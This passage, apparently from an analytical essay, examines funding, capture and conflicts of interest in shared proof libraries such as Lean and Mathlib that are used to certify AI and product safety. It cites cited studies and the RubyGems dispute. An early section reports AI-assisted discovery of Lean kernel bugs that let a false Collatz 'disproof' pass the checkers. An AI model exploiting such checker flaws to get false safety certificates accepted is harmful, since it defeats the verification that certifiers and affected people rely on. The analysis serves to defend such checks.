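| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Free of this bug, but had another | Affected |
| 14 September | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Caught both known exploits | Not stated |
| 14 September | Selsam, with internal models | Accepted the false proof | Believed free of it |
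| 14 September | Selsam, with internal models (runtime bug) | Unaffected | Not stated |

The first bug was the least worrying, and Comparator was safe from it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

The second bug, number 14576 in Lean's issue tracker, was more serious. It involved the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even and triple it and add one when it's odd. On 25 July Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The developers' post-mortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the bug to a missing check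 in how the kernel handles one kind of data type. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a small example and reported it formally. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The fix took only an hour, but the invalid proof had been public for three days by then. The speed depended on the people in charge wanting to fix the bug. A controller with a reason to delay could have taken longer, although users of other checkers would have had good grounds to complain.

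The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda. This was surprising because nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel was missing. But that version had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof used both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

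The developers conclude that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs. They're right, but a second checker protects less against deliberate attacks than against honest mistakes. If each of two checkers has a 1% chance of accepting a given faulty proof, and their errors are independent, an honest mistake gets past both only once in 10,000 times. But an attacker who knows one bug in each checker can build a proof that exploits both, so a second checker mainly makes the attack harder.

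Comparator doesn't remove the problem either. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the Collatz bug also got past comparator, which relies on Lean's own kernel unless the user also turns on nanoda. According to the Reservoir page, users who turn on nanoda need to assume only that at least one of the two kernels is correct, but in the Collatz case neither was correct until users updated.

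One of Selsam's three bugs also affected nanoda, so running both checkers wouldn't have caught it. According to the Lean Language Reference, all three needed deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. That is a good reason for mathematicians who check their own work not to worry. But to a certifier, a company that submits a safety certificate for its own product is an untrusted source. Lean's advice on validating proofs also groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones.

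The bugs also show that a company with unreleased models can find such faults first. OpenAI has such models, and its researcher reported what they found. Another company could keep its findings secret. The Lean FRO plans to work with AI research teams that have access to next-generation models, which seems sensible, but Lean's security will then depend partly on the goodwill of companies that may want certificates themselves.

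*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, points out that proof assistants other than Lean, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs. The title's question about Lean's design is fair, because the more a kernel does, the more places there are for bugs and the more work it takes to write a second checker.

### Who writes and pays for the other checkers

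Independent checkers limit what a controller could do with the kernel. If the Lean FRO, or a funder with power over it, released a kernel that accepted a false proof, anyone with a correct checker could expose the error. The developers have made rechecking fairly easy. Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena, the public benchmark of checkers, in January 2026. It had five checkers by late February and listed 36 entries on 28 November, two of them versions of the official kernel.

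The Arena gives each entry 97 invalid proofs to reject and 150 valid ones to accept. Of the 34 other entries, 13 reject all the invalid proofs, and nine of those also accept all the valid ones. Nanoda rejects every invalid proof and accepts 148 of the valid ones. It checks Mathlib in 16 minutes of processor time, about half as long as the official kernel takes. Passing the tests doesn't show that a checker is sound, since it may have a bug that no test covers.

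Lean Kernel Arena also has fewer independent checkers than entries. Two entries are the same version of one program, kefir, in different forms. An earlier entry was a modified copy of nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation", because Carneiro derived it directly from the official kernel. It therefore probably shares some bugs with that kernel, as it did in the Collatz case.

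A deeper problem is that nobody has written a full specification of what a Lean kernel should accept. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, the benchmark's launch thread, admitted that he had little to rely on besides the official kernel. In the same thread, another user noticed that the Arena had marked nanoda wrong for being more lenient than Lean on a harmless technicality. Bailey changed nanoda to match Lean within the hour. The change was sensible for compatibility, but it shows how a design mistake in the official kernel could spread to other kernels. The Arena now excludes 30 disputed or unclear cases from its scores.

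The checkers share other software too. In the Arena, they all read proofs in an export format that Lean's own tool produces, so an error in that tool could cause wrong results in all of them. Lean also relies on GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers. Since September, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in older versions could lead to false results. Any checker that used one of those older versions could have had the same fault.

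A different approach is to prove that the checker is correct, which could eventually reduce the need for so many separate programs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs about parts of the kernel, written in Lean, and the work uncovered one soundness bug. But lean4lean still had the Collatz bug two years later, so the proofs had evidently not covered the part with the bug.

The checkers' funding is harder to trace, because the Arena lists each entry's language and version but not who paid for it. The Lean FRO built comparator, and after the Collatz bug it promised to invest in more independent kernels and checkers. Amazon is the Lean FRO's largest known donor, so its money may end up supporting the programs meant to catch errors in Lean's kernel.

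A shared funder seems a fairly small worry for proof checkers. Accepting a single false proof shows that a checker is faulty, and anyone can look for such a proof and publish it. A slanted definition of harm is much harder to expose, because people can argue about it indefinitely. The more realistic risk with checkers is that the Lean FRO will choose which ones most people use.

The Lean FRO plans to make outside checking routine by February 2027. A new command will recheck a project with the official kernel or another one the user names, and a "paranoid" setting will run every kernel that comes with Lean. Lean will also include Comparator. If the plan works, many more people will run a second checker, but most will probably run whichever ones the Lean FRO includes.

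A certifier doesn't have to accept that choice. It could pick a checker that the Lean FRO doesn't fund and run it on every certificate, and the computing would cost very little. It would also need somebody to keep the checker up to date, since the Collatz "disproof" got past a version of nanoda that was only a week old.

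## The case for one main funder and what neutrality costs

A shared library's definitions, build servers and proof checkers all need upkeep, and a company that offers to pay for most of it can help the library a lot. Whether the library should accept depends on the alternative. One main funder may be much better than none, but worse than several, or than one bound by rules it can't change alone. People can easily mistake evidence that money helps for evidence that it should come from a single company.

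### Four arguments for a single funder

A company that relies on a library has a lot to lose if the library decays. Harmonic, for example, calls Lean "the backbone of our mission". A large enough stake also overcomes free riding, in which everyone who benefits from shared work waits for someone else to pay. Suppose upkeep costs $4 million a year and 30 companies use the library. If each would lose $1 million a year without the upkeep, together they would lose $30 million, but no company would spend $4 million to save $1 million. If one of them would lose $6 million, it would gain by paying the whole bill itself.

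By the same reasoning, that company has little incentive to pay for work that mainly benefits others. If correcting an old definition costs $100,000, saves the main funder $50,000 and saves everyone else $500,000, a funder that considers only its own costs and savings won't correct it. A false proof about one of its products could be disastrous for the funder, but a lenient definition might help it sell the product. A company's dependence on a library is therefore a good reason to expect it to maintain the kernel, but a weaker reason to trust it with the definition of harm.

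A rich funder can also pay for dull work. The Lean FRO currently plans to make several prototypes reliable enough for daily use, including a documentation tool and a version of Lean that runs in a web browser. Mathematicians who contribute to Lean for their own research have little reason to do this work. But a common fund can also pay salaries for upkeep. In August 2026, the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, named the first maintainers it would support this way (*Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence*, 2026). One grant pays for work on Clippy, a tool that flags likely mistakes in Rust code.

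The other two arguments are that a single funder decides quickly and keeps the design coherent. A sole funder can approve a budget in one meeting, while three companies that each pay for their own part of a library may end up with three incompatible definitions of probability. Slow decisions and incompatible designs are real dangers, but a library can avoid them without a single funder. The Lean FRO has several donors, and it recently switched from yearly plans to six-month ones because its field was changing too quickly. Mathlib has stayed a single, compatible library even though no funder appoints its maintainers. Speed and coherence seem to depend on giving a small team the authority to decide, regardless of who funds it.

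### Amazon's reasons for backing an independent nonprofit

Amazon wants an independent nonprofit to develop Lean, and Computer Weekly quotes Cook and Bice on two of the company's published reasons. The first is that people find a proof easier to trust when they can examine the tools behind it, so customers, auditors and regulators should be able to inspect those tools. The second is that Lean becomes more useful as its community grows, because a larger community produces more libraries, tools and proofs for everyone, including Amazon, to reuse.

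The argument about inspection mostly supports open code, which a single funder could provide too. But Cook and Bice also describe the tools as "community-governed", which supports neutrality because it concerns who decides what the tools contain.

Their argument about reuse also supports neutrality if outsiders hold back from projects that one company controls. De Moura similarly says that an independent nonprofit ensures the community keeps growing.

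Neither reason supports having only one funder. Amazon's contribution to the case for a main sponsor is its money. Its reasons for favoring independence are plausible partly because they're self-interested. The company wants customers to believe proofs about its products, and they would have less reason to if it also controlled the proof assistant.

### A sponsor compared with no sponsor

OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code, is the usual example of the danger of underfunding a shared library. By 2014 a large share of the world's web servers relied on it, but only a handful of developers maintained it, with very little funding. In April of that year, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code had been public for about two years.

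More money might not have helped anyone find the bug, since anyone could already read the code. But it would have paid for more people to look, and many of the companies that used OpenSSL could easily have afforded it. Each could leave the cost to somebody else, as in the example of the 30 companies. OpenSSL didn't necessarily need one main funder, though, because ten companies paying a tenth of the cost each would have bought the same number of hours.

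Rust offers better evidence about what a main sponsor adds, because it lost one suddenly. Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, developed the language, and on 11 August 2020 it laid off many of the people working on Rust. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Németh and Wachs, 2025) followed about 25,000 developers and 24,000 Rust libraries from January 2019 to February 2021. It compared what happened after the layoffs with a projection of the earlier trend.

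After Mozilla's layoffs, weekly commits (saved sets of code changes) immediately fell by about 9%, and their growth slowed from roughly 0.9% a week to 0.3%. Mozilla's staff had made only 1.1% of commits in the first half of 2020, so losing their work can't explain most of the drop. Twenty weeks after the layoffs, the numbers of new developers and new projects were both more than 20% below trend. Existing developers didn't leave at a noticeably higher rate, and the former Mozilla developers were soon as active as before. The developers with the weakest links to Mozilla's team cut back the most.

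Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's backing had signaled that Rust was good and would last. This supports having a prominent sponsor, but relying on a single sponsor is risky, since the signal disappeared when Mozilla ran into trouble. Rust survived, and by February 2021 Mozilla and four other companies, including Amazon and Google, had announced a foundation to manage it.

The study covers a single event, in the first year of the pandemic, when people's working habits were changing anyway. If the same pattern holds for proof libraries, most of the experts would stay after the loss of a sponsor, and somebody could still maintain the definitions behind existing certificates, but the library would have more trouble finding the experts' successors.

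### One dominant company compared with several

*Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (2022) examines OpenStack, a collection of open-source programs for running cloud computing services. It uses a measure of dominance from economics and reports company domination in more than 73% of OpenStack's code repositories. About a quarter of the companies in each version dominated at least one repository. Dominated projects were less likely to survive.

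That correlation doesn't show that domination kills projects. One of the study's five patterns of domination is "last remaining". If every company but one leaves a failing project, the last one will dominate it, and the project will probably die soon afterwards. In that case the failure caused the domination. In another pattern, "early incubation", a company dominates a young project, and many young projects fail whoever runs them.

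Zhang, He and Zhou (2022), in *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, describe how a company could harm a project by dominating it, which they define as making more than half of the commits. The cloud company Rackspace launched the networking project quark in OpenStack's seventh version, and quark went inactive after Rackspace withdrew in the fifteenth. Of the 34 OpenStack developers they surveyed, 18 thought domination by one company was associated with fewer other companies taking part. One respondent said minor players worried about becoming free labour for the main sponsor. The sample is small, and 18 out of 34 is barely a majority, but the group's earlier analysis of OpenStack's records found the same association.

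Having many corporate contributors didn't guarantee OpenStack lasting support. More than half of the companies that joined in a given version later withdrew, and the number contributing fell from 222 in the fourteenth version to 86 in the twenty-fourth. A defender of single funding could fairly argue that one committed company is worth more than many that come and go.

Some very successful projects also have a dominant company. Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, examined three widely used tools for building AI models, counting only developers with at least five commits:

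| | PyTorch | TensorFlow | Transformers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host company | Meta | Google | Hugging Face |
| Developers | 738 | 1,172 | 174 |
| Share employed by the host | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| Fewest people who made half the commits | 43 | 78 | 5 |
| Fewest companies that made 80% of commits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three have an elephant factor of one. In Transformers, one company made at least 80% of the commits, even though two-thirds of the developers work elsewhere. A project can therefore thrive with a dominant company, but we can't conclude from the table that dominance helps, because it leaves out projects that had a dominant company and failed.

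*Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) suggests that the value of a company's involvement depends on the project's age. Early on, projects welcome the company's money and clear direction. In a mature community, the same involvement can become a disadvantage, because volunteers and other organisations care more about fair governance by then. This pattern fits a shared proof library well, since few certificates depend on the library at the start and many may later.

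### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

In September 2022, Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. PyTorch was already free for anyone to use and modify, so the transfer changed who controlled it but not who could use it. In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) studied the effect of this change in control by tracking 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and comparing how the activity of different groups changed after the transfer.

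Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher, and all of the increase came from chip makers. Companies that build applications on PyTorch, or offer it through their cloud services, took part about as much as before. Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what economists call hold-up. A chip maker has to spend money making its chips work with PyTorch, and whoever controls PyTorch could later change the software in ways that make that investment worthless. This risk leads a cautious chip maker to invest less in the first place. The risk is smaller for a company that only uses PyTorch.

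A drone maker that writes a detailed world model on a shared library's definitions would be in much the same position as a chip maker. If one company controls the definitions, the drone maker may keep its model private or not write it at all, and others would lose the chance to reuse it. This supports Amazon's argument that independence brings in more contributors.

Meta's participation rose briefly and then fell. Yue and Nagle describe the fall as small in their draft's abstract but sharp in its introduction. The size of the fall matters because Meta made more than 70% of all commits during the study, while the main outside companies made about 7%. If 25% more participation meant 25% more commits, those outside companies would have added about 1.8% to PyTorch's total, and a drop of less than 3% in Meta's commits would cancel that out. The number of contributors rose slightly overall, but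 someone who fixes one bug counts as much as someone who works on PyTorch full time.

There are two reasons for caution about the 25%. First, OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the transfer, which gave chip makers another strong reason to work on AI software. Yue and Nagle check their result for chip makers against contributors to TensorFlow, but the comparison only helps if the AI boom would have affected both projects equally. Second, Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which took over PyTorch, although the paper states that the foundation had no role in the research.

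### What neutral bodies spend on staying neutral

Raising money from many donors takes staff time. Suppose a library needs $5 million a year and raises it from 50 donors giving $100,000 each. If each donor requires two weeks of applications, reports and meetings a year, that adds up to 100 weeks of work, or about two full-time jobs. A single donor might require a month. Very small gifts can cost more to handle than they bring in. The OCaml Software Foundation's *January 2026 update* says the foundation, which supports another programming language, doesn't ask individuals for donations because it can't process small ones efficiently.

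Neutral bodies therefore tend to rely on companies as well, and they can avoid favouring any one sponsor while still depending on their sponsors as a group. The Apache Software Foundation's *FY2026 Annual Report* describes corporate sponsorship as critical to the "vendor-neutral" services the foundation provides to hundreds of open-source communities.

An endowment could reduce that dependence. Linuxiac's *Open Source Endowment Launches to Fund Critical FOSS Infrastructure* describes a new charity that invests donations and gives away only the returns, so no donor can threaten to stop next year's grants. But this takes a lot of capital. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the Lean FRO's 20 engineers cost $4 million a year, which would require an $80 million endowment at a 5% annual payout. Simons Foundation International, Gerko and Harmonic have given the Lean FRO a total of $10.3 million.

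When several large companies share control, they have to agree on decisions. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the PyTorch Foundation's first board had representatives from nine companies, including Meta, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia. Suppose each of nine members would approve a sensible proposal nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The proposal would pass only 39% of the time (0.9⁹) under a unanimity rule, but almost always under a simple majority. Slow compromise is therefore partly a result of the voting rule, and a foundation can choose a better one. The PyTorch Foundation also reduces the delay by keeping technical decisions separate from the board.

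A majority vote can't fix a bias that all the members share. Nine AI developers governing a library might agree on a definition of harm that leaves out something all their products do. The library would count as neutral because no single company controlled it, but the people the products affect would have no vote.

### A main funder bound by rules

A library could also take most of its money from one company without letting that company decide what goes into it. PyTorch is the closest example, since Meta gave up formal control but remained a major contributor. Chip makers responded by contributing more, which suggests they had been worried about Meta's control of the project, not its involvement. If so, a library could reassure outsiders without turning down its largest donor.

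The main risk is that a company will pay less once it gives up sole control. Meta's reduced participation is a warning, though Meta may have had other reasons to cut back. A funder of safety certificates has an incentive to stay that Meta lacked. Engineers can check whether PyTorch trains a model, but customers who buy a certified product rely on definitions they will probably never read. The certificate should therefore be worth more to them, and to the company selling the product, if that company can't change the definitions alone.

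## How a library comes to serve its funder

Capture occurs when a common body's decisions repeatedly favour a funder's interest over the interests of the users it serves. A funder that controls a library but never uses its power hasn't captured it. A rule that stops a funder from changing definitions on its own doesn't guarantee that the library will serve its users, because the funder may still get its way through persuasion, hiring or fear. Even without a veto, a funder can capture a library if the maintainers keep giving it what it wants.

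### Three tests from the study of regulators

The idea of capture comes from research on government regulators. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Occupational licences, one of his examples, can keep new competitors out. He thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gained and who lost.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture too easy to find. Every regulation moves income around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Libraries have the same problem, because almost any definition makes somebody's proofs easier. Carpenter and Moss therefore expect anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

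- define the public interest, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence of a motive for capture doesn't show that capture happened. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railroads, because the regulator would come to see things the railroads' way as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney's letter, which writers have often cited as proof of capture, contains only a prediction by an interested observer and doesn't show what the regulator went on to do.

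The first test is the hardest to apply to a library. Carpenter suggests on ProMarket, an economics site, that the laws a legislature has passed can stand in for the public interest. A library has users but no statutory duty, so the nearest substitute is a written statement of its purpose, if it has one. The users of a safety library should include both the developers who import its definitions and the people who rely on its certificates, such as a pedestrian in front of a certified car.

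The second test is easier to apply to a library than to most regulators, because a library's version history shows who changed each definition and when. But if the funder's own staff wrote the first version, the definition may never have shifted. An outsider would then have to compare the definition with measurements, or with what an independent group would have written.

For both libraries and regulators, evidence of intent is usually in private messages. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because they think false alarms are more common. That standard is reasonable for accusing a company of capture but poor for deciding whether to repair a definition, since a definition that leaves out financial loss needs correcting whether or not anyone meant to slant it.

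Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Suppose buyers' own testing would prevent 60 accidents a year, and certificates from a sound library would prevent 100. If buyers stop testing and rely on certificates, a slanted library that prevents 80 is weakly captured. One that prevents 50 is strongly captured, because buyers would have been safer doing their own testing.

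### Four routes to capture

A funder can turn a library towards the funder's own interests by choosing what gets built, shaping definitions, employing the people who make the library's decisions, or threatening to leave.

A funder can steer a library without refusing anything, by paying for work on the subjects it cares about and leaving the others to volunteers. This resembles what policy researchers call agenda-setting. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how AI companies influence American policy, and agenda-setting was the channel the experts mentioned most often.

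Wei conducted 17 anonymous interviews online in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of these in Europe. The team did not contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a table of possible channels, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent in a library. This comparison is an analogy, not a finding of the study.

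| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it | Nearest equivalent in a library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Choosing what gets built |
| Advocacy | 13 | Arguing for a definition during review |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding the researchers who write definitions |
| Information management | 9 | Sharing only the test data that favour a definition |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Maintainers deferring to a famous company's engineers |
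| Media capture | 7 | Little or none |

The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, but not how well it worked. The prepared table may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. Interviewees also had trouble with the first of Carpenter and Moss's tests. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, they named 14 different goals, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews.

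The majority worried about weak regulation or none at all, whereas Stigler had worried about rules that shut out competitors. A library faces similar dangers. A funder could weaken a definition until its product passes, as with the braking constant. It could also write a definition around its own design, making a rival's equally safe product much harder to certify.

A funder usually has to persuade the maintainers before it can shape a library's definitions, and it may do so fairly. Its engineers often know the most about how its product behaves, and they may have the only measurements. The maintainers can reject a bad argument, but they can't easily tell when the funder has left out inconvenient data.

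The third route, employing the people who make decisions about the library, can work even if the funder never gives them instructions. Some of Mathlib's maintainers are already company employees. Carpenter and Moss describe a "cultural" form of capture in which regulators start to think like the industry they deal with every day, and may not notice. A maintainer who spends all week on the funder's products could likewise come to see the funder's definition of harm as natural. Under Carpenter and Moss's tests, this counts as capture only if the funder intended it.

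A threat to leave works even on maintainers who disagree with the funder. Economists have modelled regulators who would like to serve the public but fear retaliation. For a library's maintainers, the retaliation would probably be the loss of a grant, and the funder could always give another reason for not renewing it.

### Influence, dependence and honest mistakes

A funder's influence on a library is capture only if it leaves other users worse off. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a much broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Applied to libraries, that definition would count even Alex Gerko's gift to the Lean FRO as capture, although nobody has shown that the gift left other users worse off. Dependence is not capture either, since a library that would struggle without a funder's money may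 still make its own decisions. Maintainers can also add a bad definition to the library by honest mistake, which is not capture even if the definition happens to help the funder.

These distinctions are harder to apply when a funder pays only for the parts that its products need. Other users lose nothing when the funder's engineers write definitions that nobody else would have written, but maintainers have to review that work. Suppose maintainers can review 200 changes a month and other contributors submit 180. If the funder's engineers add 120, for a total of 300, and every change has the same chance of review, maintainers get through two-thirds of each group's changes. Other contributors then get 120 reviews instead of 180, although nobody refused them anything. At first this is probably an unintended side effect. If the funder knows about it and still won't pay for more reviewers, it looks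 more like capture.

Another difficult case is a funder's engineer who proposes a weaker definition that is also more convenient for everyone, though "everyone" may only mean the developers. For example, a new definition of financial harm might shorten all their proofs by ignoring losses below $50 per person. Under that definition, an AI agent that cost each of a million customers $40 would have caused no financial harm, even though they lost $40 million in total.

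Sometimes the weaker definition is better, for example because the old one made developers prove things about inputs that can't occur, and the funder's engineers may be the first to notice. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* uses a formal model to show why shutting such people out can backfire. An industry with some hope of swaying a regulator has more reason to produce useful information, so a regulator that is immune to capture isn't always best. A library could accept an engineer's proposal on the condition that it lists the claims that would become provable and that someone with no product to certify reviews the list. Even if the proposal turned out to be slanted, one bad change wouldn't amount to capture, which requires a pattern of such changes.

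In the last and most awkward case, maintainers avoid a change that they expect the funder to dislike, though nobody asked them to. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this isn't capture, because the funder did nothing. Yet users end up with the same gap in the library as if the funder had demanded it. The problem is the funder's control, which affects the maintainers' decisions even when the funder doesn't use it. This does count as capture if the funder has already punished another project for a similar change, because it has then done something to create the fear.

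### The RubyGems dispute

A dispute over software for the programming language Ruby shows how hard it can be to establish what a funder did. Ruby programmers share code in packages called gems. The programs RubyGems and Bundler install the packages, and the service RubyGems.org hosts them. Ruby Central, a nonprofit founded in 2001 to run conferences, operated the service and paid some of the programs' maintainers. In *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025), the journalist Joe Brockmeier found no indication that the maintainers had ever agreed to give Ruby Central authority over the two programs.

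Ruby Central took control of both in September 2025. *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) gives the fullest record. Its author, Richard Schneeman, is an insider who joined Ruby Central's open-source committee after the events. According to the access logs he examined, on 10 September a maintainer acting at Ruby Central's request removed three people's owner rights and invited its open-source director, Marty Haught, to become an owner. The three got their rights back on 16 September. Two days later, Ruby Central's board voted to remove the access of André Arko and Samuel Giddins, two engineers who had left paid roles there. Haught then removed four people from the project's GitHub account altogether, which Schneeman calls a mistake. Several maintainers resigned or refused to return.

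Ruby Central was short of money at the time. Brockmeier reports a 2025 budget of $1.4 million for RubyGems.org. Haught had said in June that the nonprofit hadn't raised the full amount. The software company Sidekiq had withdrawn $250,000, about 18% of that budget, over Ruby Central's choice of a conference speaker. Grants made up about 62% of funding, donated services 15%, and memberships and company sponsorships together 23%. On those figures, the e-commerce company Shopify can't have supplied most of the cash. But the grants were running out, so the next budget could depend far more on a sponsor than the last one had.

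Joel Drapper, a former Shopify employee, wrote the main critical account, *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover*. He spoke to about a dozen people involved, some of them anonymously. He alleges that Shopify threatened to withdraw its funding unless Ruby Central took over the repositories, and that it wanted Arko removed. His best on-the-record evidence comes from Freedom Dumlao, a board member who voted for the takeover. Dumlao wrote that Ruby Central had less than 24 hours to put controls in place or lose the funding that kept its services running. Arko also told Brockmeier that he had heard directly that sponsors made his removal a condition.

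Ruby Central denies this. Its executive director at the time, Shan Cureton, said that the board acted independently and that financial support did not depend on these steps. Ruby Central said it acted to keep its systems secure. It also objected to Arko's offer to provide backup on-call cover, which had cost about $50,000 a year, in exchange for server logs containing personal data. Arko says he wanted only company-level information. Jean Boussier, who had recently left Shopify after friction with its chief executive, said two former colleagues had assured him that the company never threatened to pull its funding. Ruby Central's board later attributed its actions to the breakdown of a working relationship with one person.

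Dumlao's statement is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that funding played any part. But he named no sponsor, and the condition he described was tighter access controls, not the removal of a particular person. Schneeman found a message from 26 August in which Haught already planned to remove Arko. One of Drapper's sources said Ruby Central received a conditional funding offer at the conference nine days later. The message weakens the claim that this offer led to Arko's removal, though other sources told Drapper that Shopify's pressure had begun earlier. A Shopify employee also sat on both Ruby Central's seven-member board and its three-member open-source committee, so the company's views could have reached both without any ultimatum.

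Shopify's later behaviour doesn't fit the simplest version of the allegation either. According to *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* (Arko, 2026), the company had just returned as a sponsor in July 2026 after a nine-month break, so it must have left about a month after the takeover. If Shopify had promised long-term money in return for the takeover, the deal ended quickly.

Capture by Shopify therefore remains unproven. Access clearly changed hands, but Shopify's intent is disputed, and neither Drapper nor Brockmeier identifies a change to the software that favoured Shopify over other users. There is stronger evidence of control by Ruby Central, which was also a funder because it paid the maintainers. It took control of two programs that it had no recorded agreement to govern, after one person with the right permissions made its director an owner. A nonprofit that stands between companies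 and a library can therefore become the controlling funder.

On 17 October 2025 Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the language's core team would take over the two programs from Ruby Central. Three of the removed maintainers told Brockmeier that nobody had consulted them. Former maintainers had already announced a rival service, gem.coop, which copies every package from RubyGems.org and now also lets people publish their own. *Final Word*, on the German technology news site heise, judged that RubyGems.org would probably remain the main source of packages.

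The dispute with Arko was still unresolved at the end of July 2026. By his account, Ruby Central had been threatening to sue him since October 2025. At its request, he had calculated that full compensation would be about $450,000, but he says he has asked only for an apology and his much smaller legal costs. He also says five of the seven original board members have left.

### Signs in the public record

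Somebody who suspects capture of a shared proof library can start with what it publishes. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation too:

| Sign | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- |
| Maintainers accept the funder's changes more often than other people's | The funder may submit easier changes |
| Definitions keep moving so that more of the funder's claims become provable | The early definitions may have been needlessly strict |
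| The people who can accept changes are replaced just before a grant | The timing may be a coincidence |
| More maintainers work for the funder | The company may simply be giving its staff time to help |
| Important decisions appear without public discussion | A security problem or a lawyer may require silence |

The acceptance rate is the easiest sign of capture to measure, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose maintainers accept 95% of small fixes and 50% of new definitions, whoever submits them. If the funder submits 80 fixes and 20 definitions, 86 of its 100 changes are accepted. If outsiders submit 20 fixes and 80 definitions, 59 of theirs are accepted. The gap of 27 percentage points comes entirely from what each group submitted. Comparing fixes and definitions separately would be fairer, but it could still miss capture if maintainers treated everyone's small fixes equally and favored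 the funder only on the two or three definitions that mattered to it.

A maintainer's employment is just as easy to misread. A September conference report, *Rails World '26* (Tagwerker, 2026), mentions that Jenny Shen, a senior developer at Shopify, helps maintain RubyGems.org. Her talk was about features that make installing packages faster and safer for all Ruby users, but a reader of Drapper's account might take her role as proof that Shopify controls the service.

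Outsiders also can't see some of the most important records. As Brockmeier notes, GitHub shows people's roles in a repository only to members who can change its code, so the public couldn't check who had lost access to RubyGems. A proof library could publish its own log of these roles, with a reason for each change.

A public refusal of something the funder really wanted is better evidence of independence than any written promise, although a funder could arrange to lose on a minor point. Changes that maintainers quietly avoid are the hardest to find, because there is no proposal to look up. A public list of requests, like the Mathlib Initiative's, would at least show which ones have waited for years, though some will have waited only because nobody wanted to do the work.

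## Conflicts of interest when the funder's own systems are certified

A conflict of interest exists when a second interest could distort a judgement that someone owes to others. Suppose a maintainer owns shares in a drone company and has to decide whether to tighten the library's definition of a safe landing. She has a conflict as soon as the question reaches her, even if she then decides it correctly. Capture, by contrast, requires a pattern of decisions that favour the funder.

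The usual analysis comes from medicine. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set it out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, and the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body on health, used a similar definition in a 2009 report. A conflict has three parts:

- *A primary interest*, which is whatever the person's role obliges them to protect. For a doctor this is the patient's health, and for a maintainer it is the accuracy of the library.
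- *A secondary interest*, such as money, promotion or loyalty to an employer. There is usually nothing wrong with having one.
- *A risk of undue influence*, meaning a real chance that the secondary interest will sway a judgement about the primary one.

Conflict-of-interest rules are based on a person's situation because outsiders can rarely tell what motivated a decision. Thompson and the Institute both judge a conflict by how likely it is to influence a decision and how much harm that could do. The likelihood depends partly on how much discretion the person has. Shares in the drone company hardly matter for someone who runs a finished proof through the kernel, because that job involves almost no discretion, but writing the definition of a safe landing involves a lot.

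### Five roles for one AI developer

An AI developer that funds a shared library may also depend on it in several other ways:

| Role | What the company wants | How this could affect certification of its own system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donor | Useful work for its money | Maintainers may think about the next gift when they review its definitions |
| Heavy user | Few disruptive changes | It may resist a correction that would break its existing proofs |
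| Trainer of models | A fast, reliable checker and plenty of theorems | It may learn before anyone else which harmful behaviour a definition misses |
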